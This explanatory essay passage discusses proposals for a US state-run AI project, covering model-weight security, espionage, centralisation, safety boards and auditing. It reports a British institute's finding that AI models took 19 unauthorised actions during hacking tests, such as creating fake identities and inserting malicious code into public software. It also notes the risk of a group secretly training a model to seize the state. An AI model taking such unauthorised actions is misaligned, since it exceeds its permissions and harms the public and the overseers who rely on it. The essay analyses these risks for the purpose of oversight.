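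Private labs seem to be well below that. Anthropic's current security standard, introduced in May 2025, was meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states. Its 2026 policy also requires protection against insiders. The policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection even against a company's own chief executive, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The recommendation doesn't show that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself.

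Government ownership would not guarantee SL5 security. Mythos found weaknesses in the government's classified systems within hours. RAND described attackers by their people and money, but models that are good at hacking let a small team do more with the same budget, so a system that met SL4 in 2024 might not meet it now.

Physical limits on outgoing data can make a model's weights harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in a little over two hours. If the data centre let out only one megabyte per second, copying would take more than 11 days, which would give guards time to notice. A lab that sells its model to millions of people has to let out a lot of data, but a secret project with a few thousand users does not. A state-run project could therefore keep its weights considerably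 more secure than a private lab could.

Limits on outgoing data would not stop someone from revealing methods in conversation. Researchers told the Harrises that one expert could explain some of the most valuable ideas to another in ten minutes, and that one such idea might make training ten times as efficient.

### The claim that China has penetrated every lab

The Harrises concluded in April 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American labs. They recommended assuming that Beijing knew every algorithmic secret the labs had. If they are right, a government that merged the labs would also take on the spies who work in them.

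Some of the evidence comes from public incidents. For example, hackers targeted OpenAI's employees, and a former Google engineer took AI secrets to Chinese firms. Some comes from former staff. One ex-OpenAI researcher described two security holes that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and said that managers had left the holes open for months. Another researcher reported a joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. The rest is the judgement of former intelligence and defence officials, most of them unnamed.

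This is good evidence that theft would have been easy, but weaker evidence that it happened at every lab. Much of the Harrises' case that it did rests on how easy it would have been. No public document shows that China currently has access to a particular lab's weights, but proof might well be classified, so its absence is only weak evidence against theft. Theft could explain why Chinese labs are only months behind, but so could their own efficient methods, some of which DeepSeek and others have published. It seems safer to conclude that theft happened at some labs at some times than that it happened at all of them. A state-run project should still plan for the worst, because it can't easily find out which of its new employees are spies.

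Vetting staff would be difficult. One senior researcher estimated that well over half of his lab's research staff were born abroad, many of them in China. The Chinese government pressures researchers born there through relatives at home, so even a loyal researcher can be a risk. The Harrises suggest expanding Limited Access Authorization, which lets American national laboratories employ some foreigners on restricted work without a full clearance.

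They also point out that American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies to find out what they have built, while Chinese agencies face no such restriction. The Chinese government could therefore know more about a private lab's progress than the American government does. With a state-run project, the American government would at least know what had been built.

### Theft as a shortcut

A government could steal a model instead of training one, but the benefit is limited because open-weight models are free. Stealing the best model on sale would put it about three months ahead of the best open-weight model, and stealing Anthropic's strongest internal model would put it perhaps nine months ahead. A top-priority operation might cost $1 billion and take years. The original target would be obsolete by then, though the spies could steal whatever had replaced it.

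Theft hurts the victim more than it helps the thief's long-term programme. According to the Harrises, a stolen model reduces the victim's lead in pretraining to zero. The lead can become negative, because the thief also has its own discoveries and hasn't spent its budget. The victim keeps its advantage in chips. If China ran a stolen American model on all its chips, a consolidated American project could still run about seven times as many copies. The thief would also have to steal again to keep up, unless it took the methods and people's explanations of them along with the weights.

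A state-run project would be a single valuable target for theft, but the state's intelligence agencies could also steal models from foreign rivals. An American project has little to gain from stealing while the strongest models are American. China has more to gain, and would gain even more if American labs stopped selling access to their models. At present a rival can buy access to a model and train its own on the answers. If the best models were secret, rivals could learn from them only through theft.

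### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether it would be good to merge Western labs or close all but the leader. They lean against doing so, but call their reasoning rough and their conclusion very uncertain.

Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the state, but would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. One reader commented on their note that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. For example, if a spy agency has a 20% chance of stealing from each of five similar labs, and the attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). A merged project would then be safer unless the greater effort against it raised the chance of theft above 67%. But the labs'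 models are not equally valuable, and the government could improve security at all five without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson expected centralisation to do more against weaker thieves than against China, but another reader objected that stronger defences make theft harder for China too.

Merging the labs would reduce racing between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead and leave time to slow down for safety. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and a president who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, however large the lead.

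Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. With several labs, outsiders can choose between suppliers, and rival experts have reasons to expose misconduct. A single project could keep the best models for itself, and a small group within it could more easily train a model to serve that group secretly. In the extreme case, the group could use the model to take over the state. To reduce these risks, the project could let companies adapt and sell its models, or accept legal limits on its activities. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would hold, because leaders could abandon a policy more easily than escape competition.

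The best objection is that all this assumes people stay in control of the AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. One commenter argued that if the chance is much higher, the number of projects hardly matters compared with how careful the first one to build superhuman AI is. The choice would then depend on who would run the project, which is a good reason to distrust a general answer. Another commenter thought the current American administration would appoint someone who ignored the danger.

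John Wentworth, another reader, thought Davidson and Hadshar had overlooked the most important effect of centralisation, that it would greatly slow progress. His example was fusion research, where one faction won most of the government money for its large machines, called tokamaks, and left little for other designs. Someone else replied that better magnets and materials explain fusion's recent revival, so centralisation may have resulted from slow progress rather than caused it. Davidson and Hadshar had listed bureaucracy as a drawback, but a slower project could also give safety researchers more time. People who worry more about moving too fast than about losing a race may therefore see the delay as a benefit.

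### Safety features, and who would check them

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise. She asks how a government could make such a project safer, and proposes seven features after interviews with specialists:

- fast channels for reporting dangers, and protection for staff who disagree
- rules for stopping a training run
- a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions bind the project
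- an internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates risk
- a group that follows foreign projects and prepares for crises
- a separate project to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- limits on how far AI may speed up the research.

Any worker could halt a training run, just as workers can stop a Toyota production line. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally from the board. Before training or using a more powerful model, engineers would have to give the board a safety case, an argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. The riskiest steps would need a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses.

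A single project would find it easier to pause than private labs, whose safety policies allow weaker safeguards if competitors continue development. But the project's leaders would still have to decide how much to fear foreign rivals.

Reports would have to come often. The labs' frameworks at the time called for new tests whenever effective compute had grown twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic or sixfold at Google DeepMind. At the earlier growth rate of 13.5-fold a year, effective compute would reach those thresholds about every three, six and eight months, respectively. At the faster pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, it would reach them in half the time. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, so at that faster pace each report would cover as much progress as a year used to bring.

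The oversight board would need members who understood the dangers and didn't work for the project. Few people understand them, and a merged project would already employ many of those who do. In one survey of 111 AI experts that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She bases the board on the bodies that oversee nuclear safety, whose members are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Congress would have to give an AI board stronger powers than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has, because the Department of Energy can reject that board's recommendations.

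Auditors have a similar problem. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks neither the usual inspectors general nor the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has enough AI expertise, and recommends a special inspector general. Keeping auditors independent is at least as difficult. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

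Staff would be the last safeguard. Agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have dissent channels, in which experts outside an employee's chain of command review technical objections. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI project to let employees object anonymously through a representative. But courts haven't tested whether whistleblower law protects people who use such channels. The law for contractors covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts dispute the risk. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

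Committees cleared to see secret programmes have a mixed record of overseeing them. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman was leading an investigation of wasteful war spending when he came across the Manhattan Project's factories. The Secretary of War asked him to leave them alone, and he agreed. He learned what they were for only after he became president in April 1945. Congress has since created permanent intelligence committees, but knowing a secret doesn't always give members a way to act on it. In 2011, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law too broadly, but they couldn't say how. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

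### When an official tester stops publishing

The American government already has a small body that tests frontier models, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its recent history is discouraging. By November 2026, it had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the centre had had no permanent head since. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and even OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

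None of this required classification. Officials stopped publishing, and the White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Some people think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and add to its budget of $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. The White House would have even more reason to soften them if it also ran a project of its own.

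The British institute has been more forthcoming about dangerous behaviour. It documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into a public software project (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). So a government body can test models and publish their faults, at least when another organisation owns the models.

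A law that created a state-run project could require some openness. The Defense Secretary, for example, must already send Congress the Pentagon inspector general's findings twice a year and publish them within 60 days, without the parts that would harm national security. The same rule for an AI project could cover accidents, pauses and failed safety tests without revealing how to build the model. Officials would still decide what to remove, so an outside auditor would need to see both the full and public versions, as METR did at Anthropic, and be free to say when the public one was misleading.
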